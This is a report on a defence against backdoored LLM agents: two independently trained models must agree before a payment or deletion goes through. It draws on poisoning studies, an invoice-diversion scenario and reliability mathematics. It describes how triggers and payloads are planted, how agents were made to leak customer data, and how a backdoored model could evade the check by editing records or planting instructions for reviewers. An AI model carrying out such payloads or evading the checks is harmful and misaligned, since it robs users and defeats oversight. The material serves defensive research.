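# Running an AI agent on two independently trained models to stop a backdoor in one of them

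## Backdoored agents and the idea of a second, independent model

Running an AI agent on two independently trained models is a proposed defence against backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and that stays hidden until a particular input appears. Each model chooses the agent's next action. If an action would be damaging or hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion, ordinary code allows it only if the two choices match. This defence assumes that an attacker who has tampered with one model has not tampered with the other in the same way. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed a similar arrangement, called N-version programming, to protect against ordinary programming mistakes.

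### Agents, triggers and payloads

An agent is a language model run in a loop. A user gives it an instruction, such as to find every occurrence of the word "error" in a log file. The model writes a thought and an action, such as a shell command. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs the command and returns the output as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, describe this cycle as thought, action and observation. The harness also holds the tools and credentials. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the harness largely determines how much harm a backdoor can do. The same hidden rule may produce only odd text in a chat window but destroy files where the model can run commands on a live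 machine.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, describe the model an attacker wants with a rule on o, everything the agent observes at a step, and t, the trigger. The agent does its normal job unless t appears in o, in which case it takes the attacker's action, called the payload. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) defines two rates that measure how well the backdoor was planted. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs this rate to be close to zero.

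Triggers can be ordinary. Li and colleagues tested a shopping agent that bought one particular brand when triggered by the word "sneaker", and a file-handling agent that deleted text files when triggered by ".txt". Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared a rare string, a run of ten unusual punctuation marks, with an ordinary one, any file path containing the folder name "anthropic". The attacker has to place the punctuation marks somewhere the agent will read them, such as a web page, whereas the victim's own machine supplies the file path with no further action by the attacker. In one example from Microsoft's researchers, described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the trigger is a change of date, which makes the agent download and run the attacker's code during a routine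 task.

Normal testing runs a model on sample tasks and counts how many it gets right, and a good backdoor doesn't change that count. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. On a standard set of clean command-line tasks, their poisoned models produced the payload in 0.0% of samples. To catch the backdoor, a tester would have to include the trigger in a test. Matsuoka lists possible triggers that make this close to hopeless: two or three technical terms appearing together, the name of a particular tool, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Some of these exist only inside one harness, so a buyer who gets a clean result in a chat window learns little about how the same model behaves in another system.

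Other forms of inspection do somewhat better, though none is dependable yet. Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the harmless tasks in one test suite and all of them in the other. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports more hopeful results, including that a trigger in the prompt draws the model's attention almost regardless of the surrounding text. According to Help Net Security's account, the most reliable check for later tampering is to compare a model's weights with the original, unmodified ones. This requires a trustworthy original, because the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already there.

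### Where a backdoor can enter

A supply-chain backdoor enters before the user receives the model. It can come in through any part of the training pipeline: the pretraining data (the mostly web text on which training starts), the base weights, the fine-tuning data used for more specialised training afterwards, and the people and suppliers involved. The last column of the table below matters most to anyone considering a second model, because it shows where one act of sabotage could compromise both models.

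| Entry point | Who could plant a backdoor there | Which other models the same act reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can publish text that web crawlers collect | Potentially any model, from any developer, whose corpus includes that text |
| Base weights | The base model's developer, or someone who republishes an altered copy | Every model that others fine-tune from those weights, if the backdoor survives |
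| Fine-tuning data | A data supplier, or the owner of a site or tool that a data-collecting agent visits | Every model tuned on that data, or on data that agents gathered at the same site |
| Downloaded adapter or checkpoint | Whoever uploads it to a public hub | Systems that install it, and merged models that include it |
| Insider access | An employee, or an outsider with a stolen account, who can alter stored weights | Copies of that checkpoint and models built on it |

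Poisoned pretraining data can reach the most models, and Hu and colleagues supply the best evidence that it works on agents. Their simulated attacker could only add documents to the corpus and knew nothing of the model's design or later training. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using clean data. With the file-path trigger, the agents produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. With the rare-string trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. One poisoned corpus therefore put the same backdoor into three separately trained models, but these shared an architecture and a training recipe, which two rival vendors' models would not.

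A tenth of a percent of that corpus is 100 million tokens, which is a lot for one person to get past the developer's filters. The attack still had some success at one part in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens. Matsuoka cites an earlier study in which 250 documents, some 420,000 tokens, were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, but that backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of poisoned fine-tuning, refers to cheap ways of tampering with widely scraped material such as Wikipedia, which could get poisoned text into a corpus.

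Poisoned base weights reach fewer developers but carry the backdoor more directly. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on thousands of clean samples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in one test suite and every time in the other. That may be near the worst case, since they had made a quarter to a half of the original training data malicious. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a broader study of ordinary backdoors planted during fine-tuning, found that later fine-tuning sometimes erased the backdoor, but in other cases weakened it, left it unchanged or rerouted it.

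An attacker can also poison fine-tuning data without directly editing the dataset. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent browse websites and use tools, then train a cheaper model on records of what the teacher did. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a tool's output and in web pages. The teacher obeyed some of them, and the cheaper model learned the behavior from the records.

The last two entry points need little money or computing. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that modifies a base model, and anyone can share one. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed ten poisoned examples, under $100 and about an hour to make an open-weight model write vulnerable code, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Microsoft's Lazarus technique requires no training. Its researchers changed fewer than ten rarely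 active neurons in the stored weights. An insider, or an outsider with access to a developer's storage system, could do the same.

### An experiment on a customer-service agent

Boisvert and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, showed that a small amount of poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in a tool-using agent. They had a large model attempt each of 500 retail customer-service tasks ten times, using tasks from τ-Bench, a test suite for agents that use tools, and kept 4,000 samples from the successful runs. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, on these samples. In the poisoned samples, a privacy notice with a reference code appeared in the customer's record, and the agent then sent the customer's name, address and payment details to an outside server before finishing the request as usual.

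Training on 40 poisoned samples did not implant the backdoor. With 80 the attack success rate was 1.02%, and with 100, a poisoning rate of 2.5%, it was 97.13%. The models' success on ordinary tasks remained similar to that of models trained on clean data. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack success rate was above 99% for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and 47% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Three further rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for completing clean tasks, raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but did not change the attack success rate. The reward did not penalize the theft because it never interfered with the task.

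These were small models by the standards of 2026, and even the best completed only about half of the test tasks. The attack also relied on a convenient payload. When the team changed it to send a web-browsing agent to the attacker's site, attack success fell to 69% and task success to 5%. An operator would soon notice such low task success, so an attacker who wants to stay undetected for months has good reason to choose a payload that fits within the agent's normal work.

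### Whether it has happened outside research

No one appears to have documented such a backdoor in a real attack. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a dormant implant was triggered and caused large-scale destruction. The nearest real cases did not involve this kind of backdoor. Security researchers found about 100 harmful models on the public hub Hugging Face, for example, but these contained ordinary malicious code that ran when someone loaded the file. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a test objective when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, not acting on a backdoor. In November 2026 Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

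*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, says that tampered models have already appeared in the wild, but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which someone uploaded a model altered to give false information. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the firm Exabeam, says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that caution about backdoors is valid but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". That seems fair, but nobody would have anything to report about a backdoor whose trigger has not yet come up. There could be no backdoors or a few that nobody has found, so we can't use the record to estimate how common they are.

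### Borrowing from N-version programming

Since inspection may miss a backdoor, the alternative is to assume that one model might have one and keep it from acting alone. This idea comes from N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the 1970s. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how several teams write programs from the same requirements without working together. All the programs then run on every input, and a majority vote or some other rule picks the output. Identical copies would not protect against a design mistake, because every copy would make it. Avizienis later showed that if the versions fail independently, and each fails rarely, the chance that a majority fails shrinks exponentially as versions are added. Experiments have since found that independently written programs fail together more often than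 they would if their failures were independent.

For agents, separate training pipelines take the place of separate teams. Suppose an agent pays invoices, and one invoice contains a trigger for a backdoor in the first model. That model proposes a transfer to the attacker's account. The second model, from another developer, reads the same invoice and proposes the account on file. The agreement check, ordinary code with no weights to poison, compares the two proposals and stops the payment, even if nobody had found the trigger beforehand. With only two models there is no majority, so the check cannot tell which one is at fault, and a person has to review the proposals. Comparing proposals is harder than this example suggests, because two models without backdoors can word the same action differently.

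An attacker gets past the check only if both models propose the same harmful action on the same input. Two models fine-tuned from the same poisoned base weights might well do so. A clean second model could also do so some of the time, because some triggers are themselves instructions that a model with no backdoor may follow. In the experiment with the poisoned tool and web pages, the trigger was the hidden instruction that had fooled the teacher. Before any poisoned training, the cheaper model already obeyed it in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and in 41% of tasks in WebArena, a set of web-browsing tests. After training, the figures were 100% and about 92%.

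Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how independent the two models can be and whether the added protection justifies the overhead. Developers train their models on much the same web text and sometimes on each other's outputs, and Ron and colleagues name shared training corpora and overlapping model lineages as the main confounders in their own study of AI-written programs. The second model also adds inference to every consequential action, and each harmless action the two models disagree about causes a delay or requires someone's attention. Researchers can easily stage the attack this is meant to stop, but no one has yet reported it in the wild.

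## How two models' proposed actions are compared

The models only propose actions and never handle the credentials, because the agreement check protects nothing if a model can act without it. When the agent is about to do something consequential, the harness gives both models the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far, but doesn't show either model the other's reasoning. Each model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives a value for each of its fields, such as a payee and an amount.

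Ordinary code then puts both calls into a standard form. It strips spaces from account numbers, writes dates and amounts in a single format, and rejects any call with missing or unexpected fields. Next it compares the tool names and each pair of values. If they all match, the harness carries out the standardised call and discards both originals, so nothing the code removed can take effect. If any value differs, the harness does nothing and sends both proposals to a third model or to a person.

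### An invoice with a trigger on it

Suppose a company's agent pays supplier invoices. A paper supplier sends one for £8,420, and the agent looks up the supplier's account number, which is recorded as 55810264. Model A has a backdoor. Its trigger is a meaningless delivery code that the attacker has printed on the invoice, and its payload is to replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. Model B comes from another developer and does not have this backdoor.

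| Field | Model A's call | Model B's call | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | pay_invoice | pay_invoice | Same |
| Invoice number | 4471 | INV-4471 | Same |
| Payee | Marlow Paper Ltd | Marlow Paper Ltd | Same |
| Amount | £8,420.00 | 8420 GBP | Same |
| Payment date | 2026-10-30 | 30 October 2026 | Same |
| Account number | 7730 1926 | 55810264 | Different |

The harness withholds the payment and sends both proposals to someone in the accounts department. The supplier's record contains only Model B's account number, so the reviewer can see which proposal is right. Without the delivery code, Model A would have proposed the same number as Model B, as it had on every earlier invoice. The reviewer can't tell from the mismatch which part of the invoice was the trigger, or even that there is a backdoor. But an account number that appears nowhere in the company's records is a good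 reason to stop using Model A until someone has investigated.

### Proposing separately or approving

Model B could approve or reject Model A's action instead of proposing its own. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement on changes to cloud infrastructure, such as deleting backups or opening a firewall. One agent writes its proposed change in a fixed format and attaches the evidence it gathered. Several reviewing models from different model families then vote on the change. They have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and can't run anything themselves. Trusted code weights the votes by each reviewer's past reliability and makes the change only if the weighted approvals reach a threshold.

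On 120 unsafe changes, each tried five times, the mixed panel approved 0.3%, or about two of 600 trials. A single agent checking its own proposal approved 18.5%, and a panel of copies of one model approved 21.0%. That gap probably overstates the value of mixing vendors, because the single-model panel used a small, fast model while the mixed panel could draw on two frontier models. When He and Yu removed only the diversity requirement from their system, it approved 6.9%. They generated the scenarios from templates, decided for themselves which changes were unsafe, and didn't test a backdoored model.

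Approval is attractive mainly because a reviewer can accept any sensible action, including one it wouldn't have chosen. But it requires less of the second model. If Model B were proposing a payment, it would have to find the supplier's account number itself, whereas as an approver it would see a payment to the right supplier for the right amount and would have to think of checking the number. The proposal may also sway the reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, mentions an earlier pilot in which models at later stages of a review could see previous conclusions and simply confirmed them. Song ran that pilot alone, and it hasn't been peer reviewed. He and Yu also warn that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewers inside the proposal, and a backdoored Model A could write these itself.

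Two other experiments make it less clear than He and Yu's figures suggest that a reviewer from another vendor catches more mistakes than a fresh copy of the same model. *RubricRefine* (2026) tests a method for checking and repairing tool calls before they run. The success rate was 86.1% when a Claude model checked GPT-4.1's calls and 85.2% when GPT-4.1 checked its own, and the mixed pair had only three trials. Song had models search for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing. A leading model from another vendor did not do significantly better than the original model in a fresh session, although the two found partly different errors. Both experiments dealt with ordinary mistakes. Against a backdoor, a fresh copy of Model A is a poor reviewer because it has the same backdoor and may well see the trigger too.

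The agent must also be unable to act without the second model's approval. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the Copilot command-line tool can ask a model from a different family to critique a coding agent's plans, code and tests. But the coding agent usually decides when to ask for a critique, and always decides what to do with it, so a backdoored agent could skip the critic or ignore it. CSIRO's *Voting-based Cooperation*, an entry in the Australian science agency's catalogue of agent designs, has the same weakness because the original agent coordinates the vote and then revises its own answer in light of the result.

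### Which actions to compare

Comparing every step gives a backdoor the fewest chances to act unchecked, but models often differ over harmless steps. If two models matched on 95% of steps, independently from one step to the next, they would finish a twenty-step task without a disagreement stopping them only 36% of the time. Comparing only consequential actions avoids most of these stops and most of the extra inference, but someone has to decide in advance which actions count as consequential. Ordinary code has to apply that decision, because a backdoored model could label a dangerous action as routine.

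He and Yu's system gives each proposed change a score R between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD)

B measures how much of the infrastructure the change affects, P how much privilege it needs, I how hard it is to undo, and D how sensitive the data is. U is higher when the evidence is old or incomplete, and it can only raise the score. The Greek letters are weights between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. Because R₀ uses the largest term instead of an average, an irreversible deletion scores high even if it affects only a few unimportant files. If γ is 0.9 and the deletion can't be undone at all, R₀ is at least 0.9. Low-scoring changes go to two reviewers, medium-scoring ones to four and high-scoring ones to seven.

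### Two models or three

With only two models, a backdoored one that can't steal money can still halt work by disagreeing. A third model lets the harness carry out whichever action two of them propose. In the invoice example, the third model would probably propose the account on file, so the supplier would be paid on time. However, three pairs of models could now share a backdoor instead of one, and the added risk depends on how often models fail together. The operator also has to review outvoted proposals. If the harness pays the supplier and only logs Model A's proposal, the company may keep using a backdoored model for months.

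An attacker can exploit the voting rule itself. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found such a flaw in their own protocol, where agents vote on whether evidence supports a claim. Eight honest agents split five to three for "insufficient", and two compromised agents voted "support", which tied the vote at five each. The published rule for ties favoured "support", so the compromised agents reversed the result without persuading anyone. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote.

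### When harmless proposals differ

A model often proposes different actions when it repeats the same task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email. To compare two runs at a given step, he divided the number of field values they shared by the number of distinct field values in either. The average was 0.69. The runs agreed more closely on which tools to call and in what order, with an average similarity of 0.87. Yagubyan used simulated tools and a temperature of 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in a model's choices, so a lower temperature might make the runs more similar. But he compared each model only with itself, and models from two vendors would probably match less often.

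By the same measure, the two calls in the invoice example share four field values out of six distinct ones, which gives 0.67. That is almost exactly the average similarity between repeated runs of an ordinary model, although Yagubyan's average also counts as zero any step where the runs called different tools. A check that let through calls above some overall similarity score would therefore either allow the theft or block a large share of an ordinary model's reruns. The comparison needs a separate rule for each field. Once converted to a standard form, account numbers, recipients and file paths should match exactly, while a search query can vary. Allowing amounts to differ by even 1% would let a backdoor skim £84 from this invoice.

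Most differences between reruns were harmless. Yagubyan found no significant link between how much the field values varied and whether the agent completed the task, but variation in the choice of tools was associated with failure. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 8,000 runs. Models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences on identical inputs, and accuracy was 82% to 87% on tasks that produced at most two sequences, compared with 41% to 65% on tasks that produced four or more. Hard tasks probably cause much of both the variation and the failure, so a mismatch may still be worth a person's review even when there is no backdoor.

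Some tasks have several correct next steps. An agent with three invoices to pay can start with any of them, and a careful model may look up the purchase order before paying while another pays straight away. Yagubyan's measure of matching values fell from 0.72 on clearly specified tasks to 0.52 on deliberately vague ones, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". One remedy is to give Model B the kind of action and the invoice number, and ask it only to fill in the rest. The two calls then match much more often, but Model B no longer helps decide whether the company should pay the invoice. If a backdoor makes Model A pay a forged invoice using the details printed on it, the payment might then go through.

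### Free text and code

Code can compare the recipients of two proposed emails, but it mostly can't compare their bodies. In Yagubyan's runs, the final written answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time, even when the tool calls were the same. Another option is to compare meanings by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measuring the angle between the embeddings. Xu and colleagues tried this on agents' written reasons for their verdicts, with some agents acting as attackers that gave the same verdict as the honest majority but corrupted the reasoning. The cut-off was 0.65 radians from the centre of the group. A tenth of the honest texts lay at 0.99 radians or more, while the typical attack lay between 0.58 and 0.85, and 90% of the subtler attacks fell inside the cut-off.

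A simple comparison of wording did better than the embedding. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest texts, it caught 38% to 80% of attacks, while the embedding caught 0% to 8%. Giving the agents a tighter output format helped most. It cut the spread of honest answers twenty-fold and left the attacks as far from the honest ones as before. For an agent that sends email, the models should therefore agree on a few fixed fields, and the harness should write the message from a template. The comparison should also include the body of the email. The customer-service backdoor that Boisvert and colleagues planted sent out names and payment details, and the body of an otherwise correct email could carry the same information.

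Code is even harder to compare, because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. The harness can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, as in N-version programming, but malicious code that waits for a certain date would pass. The alternative is to have a second model review the code, but reviewers miss many errors. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model in a fresh session and one by another vendor's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model in fresh sessions found 42.7%. These were ordinary defects, and an attacker would presumably hide malicious code more carefully.

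### A history the backdoored model wrote

Suppose the company's harness checks payments but lets Model A edit supplier records alone, because it treats those edits as routine. When the trigger appears, Model A changes the account number in the supplier's record and does nothing else. A week later, an ordinary invoice arrives. Both models correctly follow the altered record and propose paying the attacker, so the check lets the payment through.

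Even without tampering, a model that takes over another model's work tends to carry on in the same direction. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had the older model GPT-4o-mini run a simulated hedge fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted from its instruction to maximise profit. Newer models then continued from its record for ten more steps. These models had kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the beginning, but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift after taking over. Across all the variations, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted it. GPT-4o-mini was weak rather than backdoored, and a backdoored model could write a more persuasive record.

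The harness can limit this by requiring agreement on any edit to a record that later decisions depend on. It can also pass Model B only what the tools returned, without Model A's commentary. Just before the comparison, it can look up important facts again from a source that neither model can edit. He and Yu's system does part of this: trusted code loads the current state of the infrastructure for the reviewers, but the reviewers also receive the proposing agent's own evidence file and summary of its reasons.

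Letting the two models debate would give a backdoored one a chance to persuade the other. *The Star Chamber*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a code-review tool that sends the same code to models from several vendors. Normally the models review it separately and return typed fields, such as location and category, which the tool uses to group matching complaints. In an optional debate mode, each model also gets an anonymous summary of the others' comments. The developer has found that models regularly change their positions after reading it, which may improve the code review.

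### Systems that already use several models

A few companies and developers have described their own systems that require several models to agree, but I know of no outside test of any of them.

Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains, comes closest to having models make proposals independently. Its *Unstructured Data in Global Finance* describes a system in which several language models each extract the details of a corporate event from the company's announcement, and the network accepts the data on which they agree. PostTrade 360's *Costly corporate actions come under scrutiny in Chainlink's initiative* reports nearly 100% agreement among the models in a later phase, in which outside contributors also checked the data and filled in missing fields. This suggests that false blocks may be rare, at least when the answer is in a document and the fields are fixed, but it doesn't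 show whether the comparison would catch a planted error.

AskBaily, a marketplace for contractors, uses approval. According to Jason's *Multi-agent quorum*, models from three vendors (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) vote on actions such as signing a contract or issuing a refund above $50,000, and two must approve. A refund of $49,000 needs only one model. Jason chose three models so that there would be a majority. Each vendor's model has its own credentials, so a stolen key controls only one vote. His account is inconsistent about what happens when one model dissents. In one place he gets a call, and in another the action goes ahead and the system logs the dissent. The system's 47 tests use scripted replies in place of the models, so they show that the code counts votes correctly but not how the models would vote.

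*BATS*, a developer's white paper, describes a system with four voting nodes. Three use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the fourth runs fixed rules. Three of the four must approve any command that changes something, while simple read commands skip the vote. The live tests were a harmless code upload and two attempts to destroy files, both of which the system blocked. Fixed rules alone stopped several of the destructive commands, and none of the tests included a compromised voter. The paper gives a median of 6.5 milliseconds for approving a command by vote. That is far too short for a hosted language model to read and answer a request, so the timing probably covers the voting protocol without the models.

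## What probability theory says about agreement

An agreement check lets a bad action through only when both models propose it, so its value depends on how often two models propose the same bad action on the same input. Reliability engineers worked out the mathematics for ordinary programming mistakes in the 1980s, and it applies to language models with little change. Backdoors need a separate calculation because an attacker can choose the input on which a model fails.

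### Why separately built versions fail together

If two versions of a program each fail on a fraction p of inputs, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input with probability p². Two versions that each fail once in a thousand inputs would then fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) point out in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that early writers on N-version programming tended to hope that teams who worked independently would produce programs that failed independently.

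Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that hope is misplaced. Some inputs are harder than others. Imagine every program that developers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would fail on input x. Now pick two of these programs at random. On any one input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall rate is the average of this over all the inputs that turn up in use:

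P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

E means the average over inputs, and p is the average of θ. The second step rearranges the definition of variance, E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Since a variance can't be negative, the two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

The variance can be far larger than p². Suppose each version fails with probability 0.001 on the 99% of inputs that are easy and 0.5 on the 1% that are hard. Out of a million inputs, each version fails on 990 easy ones and 5,000 hard ones, or 5,990 in all. Both fail on 2,500 of the hard inputs and about one of the easy ones, which is 70 times the roughly 36 joint failures expected if they failed independently. If one version fails, the chance that the other fails too is 42%, compared with 0.6% for an input chosen at random.

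Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains this with an emergency cooling system that has two pumps of the same type. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail than it would be on an average day. Similarly, if one model misreads an invoice, the invoice is probably confusing, so the other model is more likely to misread it too. The formula also covers a single model that answers twice with some randomness, in which case θ(x) is that model's failure rate on input x.

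Making every version very reliable doesn't remove the problem. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with 98.98% of inputs causing no failures. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would be wrong less than once in a billion inputs. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate would take seventeen programs. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so that number is only an illustration.

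These figures overstate the danger for an agent in one respect. Eckhardt and Lee counted a joint failure as a failure of the whole system even when the programs gave different wrong answers, because they assumed the system could not safely stop. An agent that pays invoices usually can stop safely. If Model A reads the amount as £8,240 and Model B reads it as £842, both are wrong, but the check still withholds the payment because the answers differ. Only identical mistakes get through, such as when both models pick the old account number from a letter that gives both the old and new ones.

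### Versions built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both versions come from the same population, so that what is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two to come from different development methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

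P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, two versions would fail together less often than independent ones.

The table continues the example above. Each model still finds 1% of inputs hard, but the overlap between the two sets of hard inputs varies.

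| Share of Model A's hard inputs that are also hard for Model B | Joint failures per million inputs | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,501 | 70 times |
| 50% | 1,256 | 35 times |
| 10% | 260 | 7 times |
| 1% | 36 | Equal |
| 0% | 11 | 0.3 times |

Independence is a demanding standard because it requires inputs that are hard for Model A to be no more likely than others to be hard for Model B. But halving the overlap between their hard inputs roughly halves their joint failures, so a partner from a different training pipeline is worth having even if the two models are far from independent.

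*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that some positive correlation is likely in practice, and that no one could at the time justify assuming a negative one. It cites one experiment in which the correlation was positive and another, rather contrived, in which it was negative. It also warns against choosing a partner for its differences alone. A much weaker model may have different weak spots and still fail on inputs that are hard for Model A more often than a second model built like Model A would. This could happen if a company saved money by pairing a leading model with a small, cheap one.

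The formulas describe averages over many possible versions, but a company has two particular models. It can't calculate how often both fail together by multiplying their separate failure rates, and measuring this directly takes a lot of testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 inputs requires about 4,600 tests without a failure. By the same rule, showing that a pair fails together less than once in a million inputs would take about 4.6 million tests without a joint failure. Still, a pair can be useful even if the models' failures are far from independent. When Ron and colleagues had coding agents write many versions of one program, majority voting improved reliability even though the faults were correlated.

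### When an attacker chooses the input

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability can describe a deliberate attack, which some security engineers dispute. Their reason is that the attacker doesn't fully know the system and its owner doesn't know what attackers will do. The owner has to judge how likely an attack is and how likely it is to work, and a probability can express that judgement even for an event that will happen only once.

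The set of inputs to average over does change. Suppose both models have the same backdoor, its trigger appears in one input in a million, and each model then produces the payload 90% of the time. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together about once in a trillion inputs. The true rate is 0.81 in a million, a million times higher. An attacker who can send the company an invoice can also put the trigger in it, and the chance that both models then propose the payload is 81%.

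The useful quantity is therefore the probability of harm once the trigger has appeared. The formula below is a simplification made for this report, and its input values are illustrative, not measured. It assumes that model A has a backdoor.

Harm given a trigger = a[s·b + (1 − s)·e]

- a is the chance that Model A's backdoor fires and it proposes the payload.
- s is the chance that Model B also has a backdoor that answers to this trigger.
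- b is the chance that Model B, if it has that backdoor, proposes the same payload.
- e is the chance that a clean Model B proposes the payload anyway, by mistake or because the input fools it.

With no second model, the chance of harm is a. If a and b are both 0.9, s is 0.05 and e is 0.001, a shared backdoor contributes 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to the bracket and a clean model's errors contribute 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095. Multiplying the total by 0.9 gives 0.041, so the second model cuts the chance of harm from 90% to about 4%. Almost 98% of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a shared backdoor.

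| Values, with a = b = 0.9 | Harm given a trigger |
|---|---|
| No second model | 0.90 |
| s = 0.05, e = 0.001 | 0.041 |
| s = 0.05, e = 0.01 | 0.049 |
| s = 0.05, e = 0.17 | 0.19 |
| s = 0.01, e = 0.001 | 0.009 |
| s = 0.5, e = 0.001 | 0.41 |

With these values, a tenfold increase in the clean model's error rate, e, hardly matters, while making a shared backdoor five times less likely removes most of the remaining harm. A company should therefore care more about where Model B came from than about how accurate it is. Accuracy matters more when e is high, as it may be when the trigger is itself an instruction. If e is 0.17, the rate at which an unpoisoned model obeyed such instructions in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service tasks, most of the harm comes from clean models obeying the trigger.

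Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend measuring intrusion detectors, the programs that watch a network for attacks, separately for each type of attack, because an average can hide a weakness that two detectors share. For a pair of models, it would make sense to estimate e separately for triggers that are meaningless strings, ordinary events such as a date, and instructions.

Repeating the attack helps the attacker less than it might seem. Sending more invoices doesn't change s, because training already determined whether Model B shares the backdoor, but it does give a clean Model B more chances to make a mistake. With e at 0.001, a hundred triggered invoices would produce at least one matching payload about 9% of the time if the company did nothing in the meantime. But nine out of ten attempts would leave a blocked payment with a strange account number for someone to review, so the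 attacker is unlikely to get a hundred tries.

The hardest value to estimate is s. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) consider a similar problem in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, where a buyer chooses suppliers of encryption components for a motor controller and some suppliers' products may contain a flaw known to the attacker. Suppose five suppliers seem equally good to the buyer. If only one is flawed, two different suppliers can't both be flawed, so s is zero. If two are flawed and the buyer has unknowingly picked one of them, a second supplier chosen from the remaining four has a one in four chance of being the other.

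Gashi and colleagues assumed that the buyer picks suppliers at random. They also warned that flaws in different products may arise or be discovered in related ways, which their calculation leaves out. With language models, one poisoned web document could reach several developers, so counting vendors may make s look smaller than it is.

### When one backdoored model cannot act alone

Model A can't carry out its payload alone if the agreement check is trustworthy, the check covers every harmful action, and Model B is clean. The harness acts only on proposals that both models made, so Model B must also have proposed any action that goes through, based on the same information. This holds even if the defender doesn't know the trigger or the payload, and however well the attacker hid them.

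A trustworthy check requires that ordinary code compares the proposals, holds the credentials and decides which actions need comparing, and that neither model can alter that code or reach the tools by another route. A coding agent that can edit the harness's configuration file violates this requirement even if the check has no bugs.

Model B counts as clean only if it has no backdoor that this trigger activates and the input doesn't otherwise lead it to propose the payload, so both s and e must be zero in the formula. Littlewood and Strigini describe an attacker who penetrates one server and uses it to corrupt the whole group. Model A could similarly corrupt Model B by altering a supplier record that Model B later relies on.

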